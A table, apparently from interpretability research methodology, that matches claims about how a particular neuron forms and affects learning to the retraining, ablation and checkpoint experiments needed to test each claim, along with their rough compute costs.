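| The neuron usually forms before the behaviour appears | Saved checkpoints from several seeds | None if a public collection such as PolyPythias is suitable |
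| Changing the neuron late in training affects what the network learns next | Branches from the late checkpoints of several seeds, with a sham change | The final part of each run |
| The neuron helps a trained model learn a new skill | Fine-tuning with the neuron held constant, with matched controls and several seeds | Short runs |
| Certain training text causes the neuron to form | Retraining without that text and without a similar amount of other text, with influence functions to choose candidates | Full runs with several seeds, usually of small models |
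| A network can learn without this kind of neuron | Retraining with the neurons prevented, and a check that they are absent | One successful full run |
| This kind of neuron helps networks learn on average | The same, with normal and sham runs for comparison | Often 6 to 20 seeds per condition, depending on the size of the effect |
| A neuron's starting weights decide its role | Retraining after changing only those weights | Full runs of small networks with several seeds |
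| The same is true of a frontier model | Experiments at several sizes to make a prediction, then a test at full scale | At least one pair of frontier runs, and only for a very large effect |
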